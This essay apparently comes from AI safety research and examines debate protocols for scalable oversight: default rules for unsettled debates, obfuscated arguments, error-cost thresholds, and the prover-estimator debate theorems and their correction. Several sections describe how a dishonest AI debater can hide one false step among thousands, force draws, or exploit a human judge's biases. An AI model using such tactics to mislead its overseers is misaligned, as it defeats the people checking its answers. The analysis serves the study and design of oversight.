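Under the leaf rule, a debater can lose by making a true statement. After the objector raises an objection that the judge cannot settle, the claimant is winning and should reply only with something the judge can check. A correct rebuttal that the judge cannot check turns the win into a loss. If neither side has anything checkable to say and both must keep talking, whoever sets the number of turns also picks the winner, because the side that speaks last loses.

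Under the root rule, replying cannot hurt the claimant, who is already losing, and a rebuttal the judge can check would save R. The objector gains from stopping at any point the judge cannot settle, so a dishonest objector can win by deliberately choosing an obscure objection. The leaf rule removes that reward as long as the claimant does not reply to the objection. Neither rule prevents a debater from making a question harder. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes one way to do this, which is to split an easy problem into intractable subproblems.

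The reversals under the leaf rule happen because the rule treats O as established once P fails, although nobody has established it. A stricter rule could require the debaters to establish every assertion they make, even those that have been answered. O would then fail if the judge could not settle it, whether or not the claimant added P, and an unnecessary reply would do no harm. But the judge would have to examine the inner steps of the tree as well as its leaves. That might also catch some errors, since *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) warns that judges who see only the leaves may miss a term that changes its meaning between subclaims. However, the extra work could be large. A tree with q subclaims per claim and d levels below the root has q^d leaves, or 10,000 if q is 10 and d is 4. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) concludes that a good protocol should avoid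 checking most of the nodes.

The stopping problem is smaller when only one side makes claims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a protocol in which a prover makes a series of claims and a cross-examiner argues against it. If the debate breaks off over one claim, the verifier examines only that claim and awards the whole debate to the side that was right about it. The verifier in this protocol can decide that claim. If it couldn't, the undecided claim would still be the prover's, so the prover would lose under both the root and leaf rules.

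### Choosing the level

A debate protocol has to specify which level its default rule applies to, because "the party who fails to prove the point loses" gives opposite verdicts on O depending on whether the point is the root or the leaf. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* applies one default to a single step. Its checker may reject a breakdown of a claim into subclaims if the breakdown is hard to verify, even though it may be correct, as long as the checker accepts most of the obviously valid ones. A debater who proposes a breakdown therefore bears the risk that the checker cannot verify it.

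Small technical choices can also introduce defaults. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, describe two systems that combine language models with formal argumentation. One builds a tree of arguments for and against a proposed answer and scores the root between 0 and 1, with a score of at least 0.5 counting as true. If the root starts at a neutral 0.5 and the arguments balance exactly, the proposed answer wins, which is the reverse of the root rule above. The wording of the proposed answer therefore determines which side benefits from a tie. In their tests on US Supreme Court cases, the proposed answer was that the petitioner wins, so a tie would favor the petitioner.

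Their other system compares pieces of retrieved evidence and sets its defaults in the rules for which pieces attack which. When two pieces contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one, but equally credible pieces do not attack each other. If nothing else attacks them, the system accepts both and passes them to a language model for the final answer. If they attacked each other instead, both would be undecided, even under undecidedness blocking.

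Under the root rule, a winning claim has survived every objection, including those the judge could not settle, and the length of the debate cannot turn an unsettled point into a win for the claimant. But a single objection that the judge cannot settle is enough to defeat a true claim. The leaf rule protects true claims from such objections, but it can accept a claim even when nobody has refuted the objection to it, and its verdict depends on who spoke last.

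If both rules apply to the whole tree, the root rule has no effect, because the leaf rule labels every unsettled leaf *out* and no uncertainty reaches the root. A designer who wants some of the advantages of each has to apply them to different parts of the tree, much as Governatori and Maher attach a separate standard to each premise. For example, the leaf rule could cover objections to side issues, while an unsettled objection to the main claim would still count against the claimant.

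## Which AI debater should lose when neither can settle the claim?

Irving and colleagues expected an honest debater to beat a false argument by leading the judge to its flaw. In 2020, experiments with human debaters uncovered false arguments whose flaw neither side could find. The arguments do not settle such a debate, so the default rule has to decide who wins.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

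Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested the debate protocol on physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so the judges could follow an argument but were unlikely to know the answer already.

The team changed the rules whenever a dishonest tactic worked. Some debaters gave evasive answers, so the new rules made both sides list their claims and objections, then continue with one claim or objection. Others used an ambiguous word in one sense early on and another later. The team countered this with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the original statement. In human debates, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate stood in for the copy.

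One tactic, the *obfuscated argument*, still worked after all these changes. It is a long argument for a false conclusion, with so few flawed steps that neither debater can find one, although both know the conclusion is false. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Suppose the debate is about whether this number has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test that detects non-prime numbers without finding their factors, then proves that the test is reliable in two steps, by showing that a lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and also makes two claims, that no prime factor is below X and that none is above X.

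At least one of the dishonest claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. A debater who always knew which was false could find a factor by halving the range about a thousand times. The dishonest debater can likewise complain that one of the two steps in the honest proof must be wrong, without saying which.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that a proof about a test is much easier to check than a claim about factors, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence that it is correct. The honest debater could not make a similar case in the physics debates, because an expert may distrust an argument based on intuition built up over many similar problems, which a judge cannot assess. As far as the team could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every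 physics question they had been studying.

### Hiding one false step among a thousand

The general method is to choose a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, either the debater is defending something true, or the argument contains enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

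Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. Let F be a false claim, and let A be a claim with a 50% chance of being true. F follows from two statements, "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the second statement is false because A is true and F is not. If A is false, the first statement is false, and the second counts as true because its condition is false.

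The debater now takes two more claims with a 50% chance of being true, B and C, and replaces the two statements with four:

1. If B, then A.
2. If statement 1 is true, then A.
3. If C, then "if A, then F".
4. If statement 3 is true, then "if A, then F".

Statements 1 and 2 together prove A. Statements 3 and 4 prove "if A, then F", so all four together prove F. Again, exactly one is false:

| Is A true? | The other claim that matters | False statement |
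|---|---|---|
| yes | C is true | 3 |
| yes | C is false | 4 |
| no | B is true | 1 |
| no | B is false | 2 |

Each further round doubles the number of statements, but only one is ever false, so after ten rounds one statement in 1,024 is false. Someone who knows that F is false, but knows nothing about A, B, C and the rest, can only conclude that each statement is about 99.9% likely to be true.

### What the judge sees

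If the long argument is instead honest and the dishonest debater objects to it, the judge sees almost the same debate. One side says the argument is probably sound, and the other says it must contain a mistake somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct if it is obfuscated.

In the physics debates, a judge would have to distinguish between very similar probabilities. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest arguments as trees, each with around 30 nodes and less than half of it expanded. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

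Such small differences accumulate. If an argument needs 30 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be right, the whole argument is 74% likely to be right. At 96% per step, that falls to 29%. An objector can therefore make an honest argument look wrong without identifying an error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves a limit on how well a judge can tell a true argument from a false one by checking parts of it. The judge has an honest second debater to help, but the theorem assumes that both can learn a human judgment only by asking for it. Suppose an argument splits each claim in two until it reaches 1,024 separate leaves, all of which must be true. If the judge checks m leaves, there is some false version of the argument whose chance of being accepted is within m/1,024 of the true version's. Ten checks therefore make a difference of less than one percentage point. To be right 90%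 of the time on both the true and the false version, the judge would need at least 820 checks.

With enough time for that many checks, the debate would serve little purpose because, as Barnes and Christiano point out, both debaters could write out their whole arguments for a checker. They conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments small enough that random checks would find a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make them wrong.

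### Four possible default rules

For all other arguments, the designers have four main options, and each one fails some honest debater:

| Default rule | Honest debater it sacrifices | Dishonest strategy it invites |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer loses | a proposer whose true answer needs a long or delicate argument | insisting that there is an error somewhere |
| The challenger loses | a challenger who knows the answer is false but cannot find the error | obfuscated arguments |
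| Neither wins | whichever debater is right | making a losing debate impossible to settle |
| The judge's leaning decides | a debater whose true answer sounds implausible | playing to the judge's existing beliefs |

*The proposer loses.* *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) suggests that more complicated arguments may be harder to defend, even when they are true. If so, proposers under this rule would learn to prefer a simple answer they can defend to a better one they cannot. Prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to withstand obfuscated arguments, uses a version of this rule.

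*The challenger loses.* In classic debate protocols, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a debater who can't identify a flaw in the opponent's argument loses. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* has a current example, a protocol with a prover and a cross-examiner. The prover wins if the cross-examiner never objects. After an objection, the prover still wins unless the probability it stated for the disputed step differs from the verifier's estimate by at least a fixed margin.

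That protocol can safely favour the prover because the prover has to go through every step and so can't hide a flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes the drawback that a debater defending a piece of software, for example, would have to document how and why every part of it works, instead of only the part in dispute.

*Neither wins.* The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* says judges should settle a debate, or at least express high confidence, only if they have a fully satisfactory reason to believe the answer. A judge may think that one debater was clearer and answered every point, and still not be convinced, so this rule reduces the reward for polish. But a debater with a false answer would rather draw than lose, and the safety case sketch notes that obfuscated arguments can force a draw.

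*The judge's leaning decides.* The same talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describes training debaters on the judge's confidence. If the judge is 75% confident in answer A, the debater arguing for A gets a small positive reward and the opponent a small negative one. Debaters are supposed to support factual claims with evidence, such as a scientific paper or code that the judge can run. This makes it harder to invent facts, but it would not expose a false step that nobody can locate. When the arguments give the judge so little help in deciding, the judge's leaning mostly reflects prior beliefs and the debaters' style.

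### Completeness against soundness

A debate protocol is *complete* if a proposer with a true answer can win by arguing honestly, whatever the challenger does. It is *sound* if an honest challenger can defeat a false answer with high probability, whatever the proposer does. A rule that the proposer loses unsettled debates gives up completeness in those debates, while a rule that the challenger loses them gives up soundness.

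Suppose the judge can't distinguish an honest argument for a true answer from an obfuscated argument for a false one. Whatever rule the judge follows, true and false answers then win with the same probability, a. If the proposer loses, a is 0, so the protocol is perfectly sound but accepts no true answers. If the challenger loses, a is 1, and every answer wins, true or false. With a coin toss, each wins half the time. Raising a accepts more true answers but also more false ones, so a better protocol has to make the two arguments look different to the judge.

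*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* does this for robust arguments by using both defaults in one protocol. The proposer, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. If her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, the challenger, Bob, can point this out and she loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with weights that depend on the structure of the argument, and Alice defends it in the same way. Finally, the judge checks a single leaf, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

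Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. Alice says that 66 do, and Bob checks one of those 66 at random. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17, and Bob has more than a one in four chance of picking one of them. If she had said 50, a single error could change the result, and Bob's chance of finding it would be only 1 in 50. The same problem arises when an argument needs every one of its n subclaims to be true, because a single false subclaim makes the argument fail and a random check has only a 1 in n chance of finding it.

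Bob can catch a false answer without knowing where the errors are, but he needs many attempts. If he has a one in four chance of succeeding at each of four levels, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 256 chance of catching a false answer. About 1,200 runs would catch it 99% of the time. With 99 subclaims at every level, checking all the leaves would take about 96 million judgments.

This makes the protocol sound without letting Bob win every unsettled debate. An honest Alice still loses when exactly 50 papers support her claim, even though it is true, unless she can find a sturdier argument for it. The designers could let her make more fragile arguments, but they would have to run more debates to catch a false one.

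### What each mistake costs

How much completeness to give up for soundness depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let p be the probability that the claim is true. Accepting a false claim costs *a*, and rejecting a true one costs *r*. A correct verdict costs nothing. The expected costs are:

- Accepting the claim: (1 − p) × *a*
- Rejecting the claim: p × *r*

Accepting is better when (1 − p) × *a* < p × *r*. Moving the terms with p to one side gives *a* < p × (*a* + *r*), and therefore:

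**Accept when p > *a* / (*a* + *r*).**

Legal scholars have long used the same rule for criminal trials. Koppl (2018), citing a 1968 article by John Kaplan, states the rule as convicting only if the expected harm of acquittal exceeds its expected benefit. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the threshold as 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. Substituting *a* for Di and *r* for Dg gives the formula above.

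Suppose the claim is "this plan is safe". If running an unsafe plan is nine times as bad as abandoning a safe one, the threshold for accepting the claim is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%.

| Probability that the plan is safe | Costs 9 and 1: accept | Costs 9 and 1: reject | Equal costs: accept | Equal costs: reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
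| 80% | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A judge who is 80% confident in the plan should reject it if accepting a false claim is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one, and accept it if the two errors are equally bad. When they are equally bad, the judge simply picks the side that seems more likely to be right. As accepting a false claim becomes relatively worse, the threshold approaches 100%, and the proposer loses whenever there is real doubt. If rejecting a true claim is much worse, the challenger loses in those cases instead.

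"Neither wins" makes sense only if there is something else to do, such as a further test. Suppose the loss is 9 for accepting a false claim, 1 for rejecting a true one, and 0.3 for running a test that would settle the matter. The test then has the lowest expected loss whenever the probability that the claim is true lies between 30% and about 97%.

A high threshold reflects a preference for one kind of mistake over another and does not make the judge more accurate. A reply in the discussion of *Parallels between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* makes the same point about proof beyond reasonable doubt, which serves a policy of erring toward too little punishment rather than too much. The threshold also doesn't determine how often each kind of mistake occurs. If every plan that reaches the judge is safe, all the mistakes will be wrongful rejections, even with a threshold of 90%.

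The formula also needs a value for p, which is hard to estimate when the debate has settled nothing. Gunther gives criminal judges both a threshold and a prior, which is the probability of guilt before they consider the evidence. In a debate, the natural prior is how often unrefuted arguments of this kind are right. But the rule can change that figure. Suppose 95% of long unrefuted arguments are honest at first, so the judge accepts them all under a 90% threshold. Training then rewards obfuscated arguments, and debaters produce more of them. If the honest share falls to 70%, the judge should reject them all, even though the threshold is still 90%. A designer therefore has to estimate p for debaters who have already adapted to the rule.

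### When should the proposer lose?

Having the proposer lose undecided debates works well if the debate is about an action and doing nothing is safe. The safety case sketch describes an AI agent that does research in a sealed datacentre and sends out a paper. The company debates the paper several times and uses it only if it is judged true every time. Wrongly rejecting a paper wastes some work, perhaps a 12-hour run of the datacentre, but using a sabotaged one could mislead the company's research.

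Repeating the debate reduces the risk that a false paper passes because of a judge's random error. Repetition doesn't help against an obfuscated argument if every debate ends unsettled, because the same default rule then decides each one. If that rule makes the challenger lose, a false paper could pass every time.

Doing nothing can be harmful. If attackers are already exploiting a security hole, rejecting a repair because nobody can prove it correct leaves the hole open. Rejecting a good repair may then do more harm than accepting a bad one, in which case the formula favours the proposer.

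The rule has no such justification when the debate is between two rival answers. Suppose one debater says a ball on a string speeds up, the other says it slows down, and neither can settle the question. If the first speaker counts as the proposer, the second answer wins only because its defender spoke second. The order of speaking would also decide the dispute about RSA-2048, and if the honest debater went first, the judge would conclude that the number is prime.

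Rewording the question can have the same effect even if there is a safe alternative:

| Question | Proposer's answer | Result if the debate is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Is the plan safe? | "Yes, it is safe." | The proposer loses, and the plan does not go ahead. |
| Is the plan unsafe? | "Yes, it is unsafe." | The proposer loses, and the plan goes ahead. |

The evidence is the same in both rows, so whoever words the question can decide what happens to the plan.

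One reply is to attach the burden of proof to a role instead of a proposition. In prover-estimator debate, the prover may answer yes or no and bears the burden either way. A system arguing for the plan can then be the prover under either wording, answering "yes" to the first question or "no" to the second, and it loses if it cannot support that answer. This resembles the rule from *Schaffer v. Weast*, which placed the burden on the party seeking relief.

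Designers who attach the burden of proof to a role still need a second rule for what to do with the plan. If the prover argues that the plan is unsafe and loses, nobody has shown that it is safe. The second rule could be that a plan may go ahead only after a prover has won the case for its safety. The designers also have to decide who gets the role of prover. For rival answers about the ball, they could assign it at random. Each answer would then lose half of the unsettled debates, which removes the bias but leaves the rewards in those debates to chance.

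Another reply is to attach the burden of proof to the consequences of each error, as the error-cost formula does. If the claim becomes "the plan is unsafe", wrongly accepting it means abandoning a safe plan, which has an error cost of 1. Wrongly rejecting it means running an unsafe plan, which has an error cost of 9. The threshold for accepting "unsafe" is therefore 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A plan that is more than 10% likely to be unsafe is less than 90% likely to be safe, so the plan is blocked in exactly the same cases as before, because rewording the claim swaps the error costs along with the probabilities.

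Barnes and Christiano's revised rules avoid the problem differently. Each debater proposes an answer, and the judge decides which is better instead of whether one claim is true. The wording of a single claim then can't shift the burden of proof, but an unsettled debate becomes a tie. If the two answers are equally likely to be right and would do equal harm if wrong, the formula doesn't favor either one, and any rule that names a winner is arbitrary.

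## How does prover-estimator debate place the burden, and what does that cost?

Prover-estimator debate avoids ties between rival answers because only one debater defends an answer. The *prover* answers the question and splits the answer into subclaims. The *estimator* only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. To earn a reward, the prover must identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater can find a flaw, the prover can't do this, so the estimator wins.

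Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving, Georgios Piliouras and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to handle obfuscated arguments. They corrected its main theorem in the July 2026 version of their paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

The prover bears the burden whether it answers yes or no, so the rule is fair only if a correct answer of either kind can be supported. The theory therefore covers only questions where the correct answer has a checkable argument, whether it is yes or no. "Does this program contain a security hole?" may not qualify, because one example is enough to show that a hole exists, but showing that none exists requires an argument about the whole program.

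### One round and its payment

The debate opens with the prover's answer and the estimator's probability that the answer is yes. Rounds then count down from d to 0, where d is the number of times the prover splits a claim. Let p be the estimator's probability for the current claim. Each round above 0 goes as follows:

1. The prover calls p too low (a = 1), too high (a = −1) or about right (a = 0).
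2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims. A rule fixed in advance determines the truth of the claim from the truth of the subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on the answers to earlier ones.
4. The protocol uses these probabilities to draw a random true-or-false answer for each subclaim, then applies the rule. The result, v, is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false.
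5. The prover receives r^k × a × (v − p), where k is the number of the round, and the estimator loses the same amount.
6. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round.

The ratio r is less than 1, so later rounds count for more. In round 0 a human judges the current claim, and that judgment replaces v. The prover also gets an opening reward of r^(d+1) if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer. An honest prover is therefore rewarded even if the estimator agrees with it from the start.

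Suppose the current claim is true, the estimator gives it a probability of 0.6, and the prover says that is too low. The prover offers three subclaims, and the claim is true if at least two of them are. If the estimator gives each subclaim an independent probability of 0.9, the claim's implied probability is 0.972, which contradicts the estimator's earlier 0.6. For exposing this inconsistency, the prover earns r^k × (0.972 − 0.6) = 0.372 × r^k on average.

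The estimator could stay consistent by giving each subclaim a probability of about 0.57. But if all three are true, each estimate is off by 0.43, and the prover can take one of the subclaims into the next round, where the stakes are higher. The estimator can keep passing the error down until the human judges a claim directly.

Prover-estimator debate penalizes vague doubt, which can win under a simple rule that the proposer loses if a claim is left undecided. An estimator that gives low probabilities to true subclaims loses reward when the prover picks one of them and the human finds it true.

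### One false subclaim among ten

Suppose the prover defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. In the RSA-2048 debate, the honest side lost because it could not name the false step. Here the estimator can give the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 0.9, without naming the false one.

These numbers would be inconsistent if the estimator treated the subclaims as independent, since ten independent subclaims at 0.9 would all be true 35% of the time. The prover could then earn reward by arguing that the estimate of 0 is too low. But the estimator can correlate the subclaims so that exactly one is false in every random draw. The main claim is then false in every draw, which matches the estimate of 0.

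Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's 0.9 is usually off by only 0.1. If the prover splits that subclaim into ten in the same way, the estimator gives each of the new ones 0.99 and is usually off by 0.01. Suppose the human now judges one of them:

| Prover's call | Payment if the subclaim is true (99% likely) | Payment if it is false (1% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
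| too low | +0.01 | −0.99 | 0 |
| too high | −0.01 | +0.99 | 0 |
| about right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prover nearly always gains a tiny reward by calling the estimate too low, but the rare loss cancels these gains, so hiding the flaw from both sides gets the prover nothing on average. The estimator "wins" only on average, since a dishonest prover can still come out ahead in a single debate.

### What the theorems guarantee

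The soundness result limits what any prover can earn. For every prover strategy, there is an estimator strategy that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most

**m × (the probability that the prover's answer is correct) + η.**

Here m is the opening payment, r^(d+1), and η is a small allowance for the estimator's imperfections. A prover that always gives the wrong answer can therefore earn at most η on average.

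The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, in proportion to q × 2^(2q) × n × d² / η², where q is the number of subclaims per split and n is the length of the question. The factor q × 2^(2q) is about 10 million for ten subclaims and 22 trillion for twenty. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes the two debaters' computing power as comparable, but they are comparable only if q is small and stays fixed as the questions grow.

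The proof only requires the estimator's probabilities to be good enough that the prover cannot, on average, tell them from the truth, so the estimator need not know which subclaims are true. The proof starts with uniform probabilities, corrects them whenever the prover could exploit a systematic error, and shows that a limited number of corrections is enough. Each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so although the proof shows that a good estimator exists, training would have to find one by other means.

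The completeness result protects an honest prover. It earns a guaranteed average margin against any estimator, even one with unlimited computing power, under two assumptions:

- *Provability*: the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its argument.
- *Stability*: small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a limited effect on the claim above them.

Soundness does not depend on either assumption. An estimator can keep a dishonest prover from profiting even if an argument is unstable or contains subclaims that nobody can answer.

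Together, the two results imply that the prover benefits from honesty when it commits to a strategy first and the estimator then responds, an arrangement called a *Stackelberg game*. The order matters because the proof constructs each estimator for a particular prover. The prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 4ε, where ε is a small tolerance, if both assumptions hold on nearly all questions and each player comes within about ε × m / 2 of its best possible payoff.

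*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* removes the dependence on which debater commits first. Its protocol covers the same class of problems, and each debater's best strategy is to be honest and correct, whatever the other does. The paper also shows that no protocol for these problems can do better if it learns about human judgments only by asking for them.

### Stability and the honest prover's margin

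The number ρ measures an argument's stability, with a lower ρ meaning a more stable argument. If the estimator's overall probabilities for the subclaims are each off by at most ε, the chance that the claim they support comes out wrong is at most ρ × ε.

The standard example is a claim that a majority of drug studies support, with ρ = 4. Eight supporting studies out of twelve would give this value. If the estimator is off by at most ε on each of the eight, the average number that wrongly come out negative is at most 8ε. Overturning the majority takes at least two such errors, so the probability of this is at most 8ε / 2 = 4ε.

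The honest prover's guaranteed margin is 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4 and three splits, it is 1/4^4, or 1/256. This follows from setting r to 1/ρ, so that the stakes grow fourfold in each round:

| Stage | Stake |
|---|---|
| Opening payment | 1/256 |
| Round 3 | 1/64 |
| Round 2 | 1/16 |
| Round 1 | 1/4 |
| Round 0, judged by a human | 1 |

Suppose the prover's claim is true. If the estimator agrees completely, it loses only 1/256, at the opening. If it gives the claim a probability of 0, its error is 1. Stability prevents the estimator from consistently cutting the largest error to less than a quarter of its size at each split, so an error of at least 1/64 remains after three splits. When the human judges, the estimator is penalized for that error at full stakes. It therefore loses at least four times as much by denying the true claim as by agreeing with it.

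The margin depends heavily on how strong the majority is:

| Supporting studies out of 12 | Errors needed to overturn the majority | ρ | Guaranteed margin after three splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 1/16 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 1/81 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 1/256 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 1/2,401 |

These margins assume that every claim in the tree is equally well supported, and that the designers set r to match.

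A small margin makes training harder because payoffs vary widely between debates. With a margin of 1/256 and ε = 0.05, the theorem guarantees that the prover will be right at least 80% of the time, provided both players come within about 0.0001 of their best payoff. The final round alone can raise or lower a payoff by almost 1. If payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.5, a trainer would have to average about 16,000 debates to reduce the standard error to 1/256.

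### What the earlier version got wrong

The definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem caused an error, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired. The old definition limited errors in *conditional* probabilities, meaning the estimator's probability for a subclaim given the answers to earlier ones. The new definition limits errors in *marginal* probabilities, meaning the overall probability of each subclaim.

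Suppose eight of the twelve drug studies support the drug, but the estimator assigns a 10% chance to a shared flaw that would mean none of them does. Its marginal probability for each of the eight is 0.9, which is off by only 0.1. But given that one of them doesn't support the drug, its conditional probability for each of the others is 0, which is off by 1.

The old definition covered only estimators whose probabilities stayed close to the truth regardless of earlier answers. An argument could therefore count as stable even if nothing limited the damage from linked errors like these. The new definition covers linked errors because it is based on the size of each overall error and allows errors to occur together.

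The repair also makes stability look less tolerant of errors. Under the old definition, an error could shrink as it moved up the tree, because small independent errors tend to cancel out in a majority vote, but linked errors don't cancel. Even when all twelve studies are supportive, ρ = 2, because an estimator can arrange for half of them to fail at the same time.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary written before the correction, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) suggested building stable arguments by taking a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. They acknowledged that a judge would need some reason to believe the pieces were independent. For example, ten news reports may all repeat one press release, and checking that each report exists would not reveal the shared source. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, discusses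 this weakness, although no one who works on debate had checked its analysis when it was posted.

### The price: true claims with fragile arguments

The protocol rejects a true claim if the prover has only fragile arguments for it. Suppose a true claim rests on ten subclaims, all of which must hold, and each of these rests on ten more in the same way. After three splits there are 1,000 bottom-level claims, all true. The designers have set r to 1/4, expecting arguments with ρ = 4, but this argument has ρ = 10.

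The estimator can respond as if one of the 1,000 claims were false. It gives the main claim a probability of 0 and the claims at the next three levels probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. Because these probabilities are consistent with each other, the prover gets no reward until the human judges a bottom-level claim and finds it true. Even then, the reward is only 0.001, because the estimator was off by only that much.

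| Argument for the true claim | Estimator's loss if it agrees | Estimator's loss if it denies the claim | Cheaper for the estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim has ρ = 4 | 1/256 | at least 1/64 | agreeing |
| Every claim needs all ten subclaims | 1/256 | 1/1,000 | denying |

With the fragile argument, the estimator does better by denying the truth. If it settles on that response, the prover would get a larger reward for agreeing that the claim is false (1/256) than for defending the truth (1/1,000).

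The designers could set r to 1/10 to accommodate such arguments, but the guaranteed margin would drop to 1/10,000. Tolerating more fragile arguments therefore makes honest and dishonest provers harder to tell apart.

The prover needs to find only one stable argument for its answer. In software review, for example, it could supply many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one of them would not undermine the overall argument. The protocol should reward the prover for looking for such an argument. But some true claims may have no stable argument that the prover can find, and the protocol then treats them like false ones.

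*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* defends this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol cannot distinguish true from false arguments when both are unstable. As with the disputed plan earlier, this is safe only if a failed claim of danger does not count as permission to go ahead.

### Does this solve the original problem?

Beth Barnes, who had helped uncover obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But Barnes did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for debate, because a judge could always get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and Barnes did not think the new protocol solved the examples from the 2020 post.

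Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch based on debate, questioned this. He suggested that Barnes might already have known that obfuscation only threatens completeness, though the result would still be news to most people familiar with the problem. Or Barnes might be objecting that the estimator would need too much compute in practice. Barnes confirmed the first reading, having always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem.

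Irving agreed with Barnes's original comment and called for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. So the two sides disagreed more about how much of the theorem was already clear than about what it proves. Barnes's point holds even after the correction, because the protocol still doesn't cover fragile honest arguments.

Barnes saw two ways the remaining problem might be manageable. One is that it may rarely come up, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters usually have a short, stable argument available. The debaters in the 2020 experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

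The other is a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. A mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, but not which range of numbers contains a factor of RSA-2048. Such a protocol could accept some long, fragile arguments that prover-estimator debate rejects.

When Thomas Kwa asked for a claim that might lack a stable argument, Barnes pointed to proofs that need every step to be correct and any other argument where errors accumulate. Barnes was discussing the 2025 definition, which required errors to shrink. The corrected definition does not exclude a proof with ten necessary steps outright, but such a proof has ρ = 10.

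Barnes added that stability trades off against compactness, and that the speed at which a debate yields evidence about who is dishonest is what matters. For example, splitting a proof with 1,024 necessary steps in two at each level gives ρ = 2, which looks stable. But reaching the individual steps takes ten splits, and the margin falls to 1/2^11, or 1/2,048.

Irving stressed that provability also matters. Without it, someone could restate a problem mathematically so that it had plenty of independent evidence, but the prover could not answer the resulting questions. Pfau proposed testing whether stable arguments are available with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where the debaters can see the proof and the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could offer a valid but different proof, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence of which proof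 the textbook uses.

Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. In the example with ten subclaims, the prover could pick the false one, call the estimate of 0.9 too high, and earn 0.9 if a human judged it next. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same knowledge and similar computing power, such as two copies of one model. Letting the estimator read the prover's reasoning would help maintain that balance, but a stronger prover could still make arguments that the estimator cannot handle.

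Charlie Steiner said that the human judge might make systematic errors, such as judging a claim's plausibility by how cheerful it is. The prover writes and selects the subclaims, so it could exploit that bias. Irving agreed that this is a serious problem and said that some protocols might withstand certain kinds of error. Placing the burden on the prover does not help, because the prover can meet it with a subclaim that the human misjudges.

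### A first training test

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with the protocol on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with a claim that one of the answers was correct. The prover split the claim into subclaims, the estimator gave each a probability, and the prover chose which subclaim to continue with. At the end of the debate, larger language models replaced the human judge and decided by majority vote over several checks.

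Both debaters started as copies of a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, each with three full debates per sampled question. It updated the estimator after every iteration and the prover after every fifth. The prover's updates used reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

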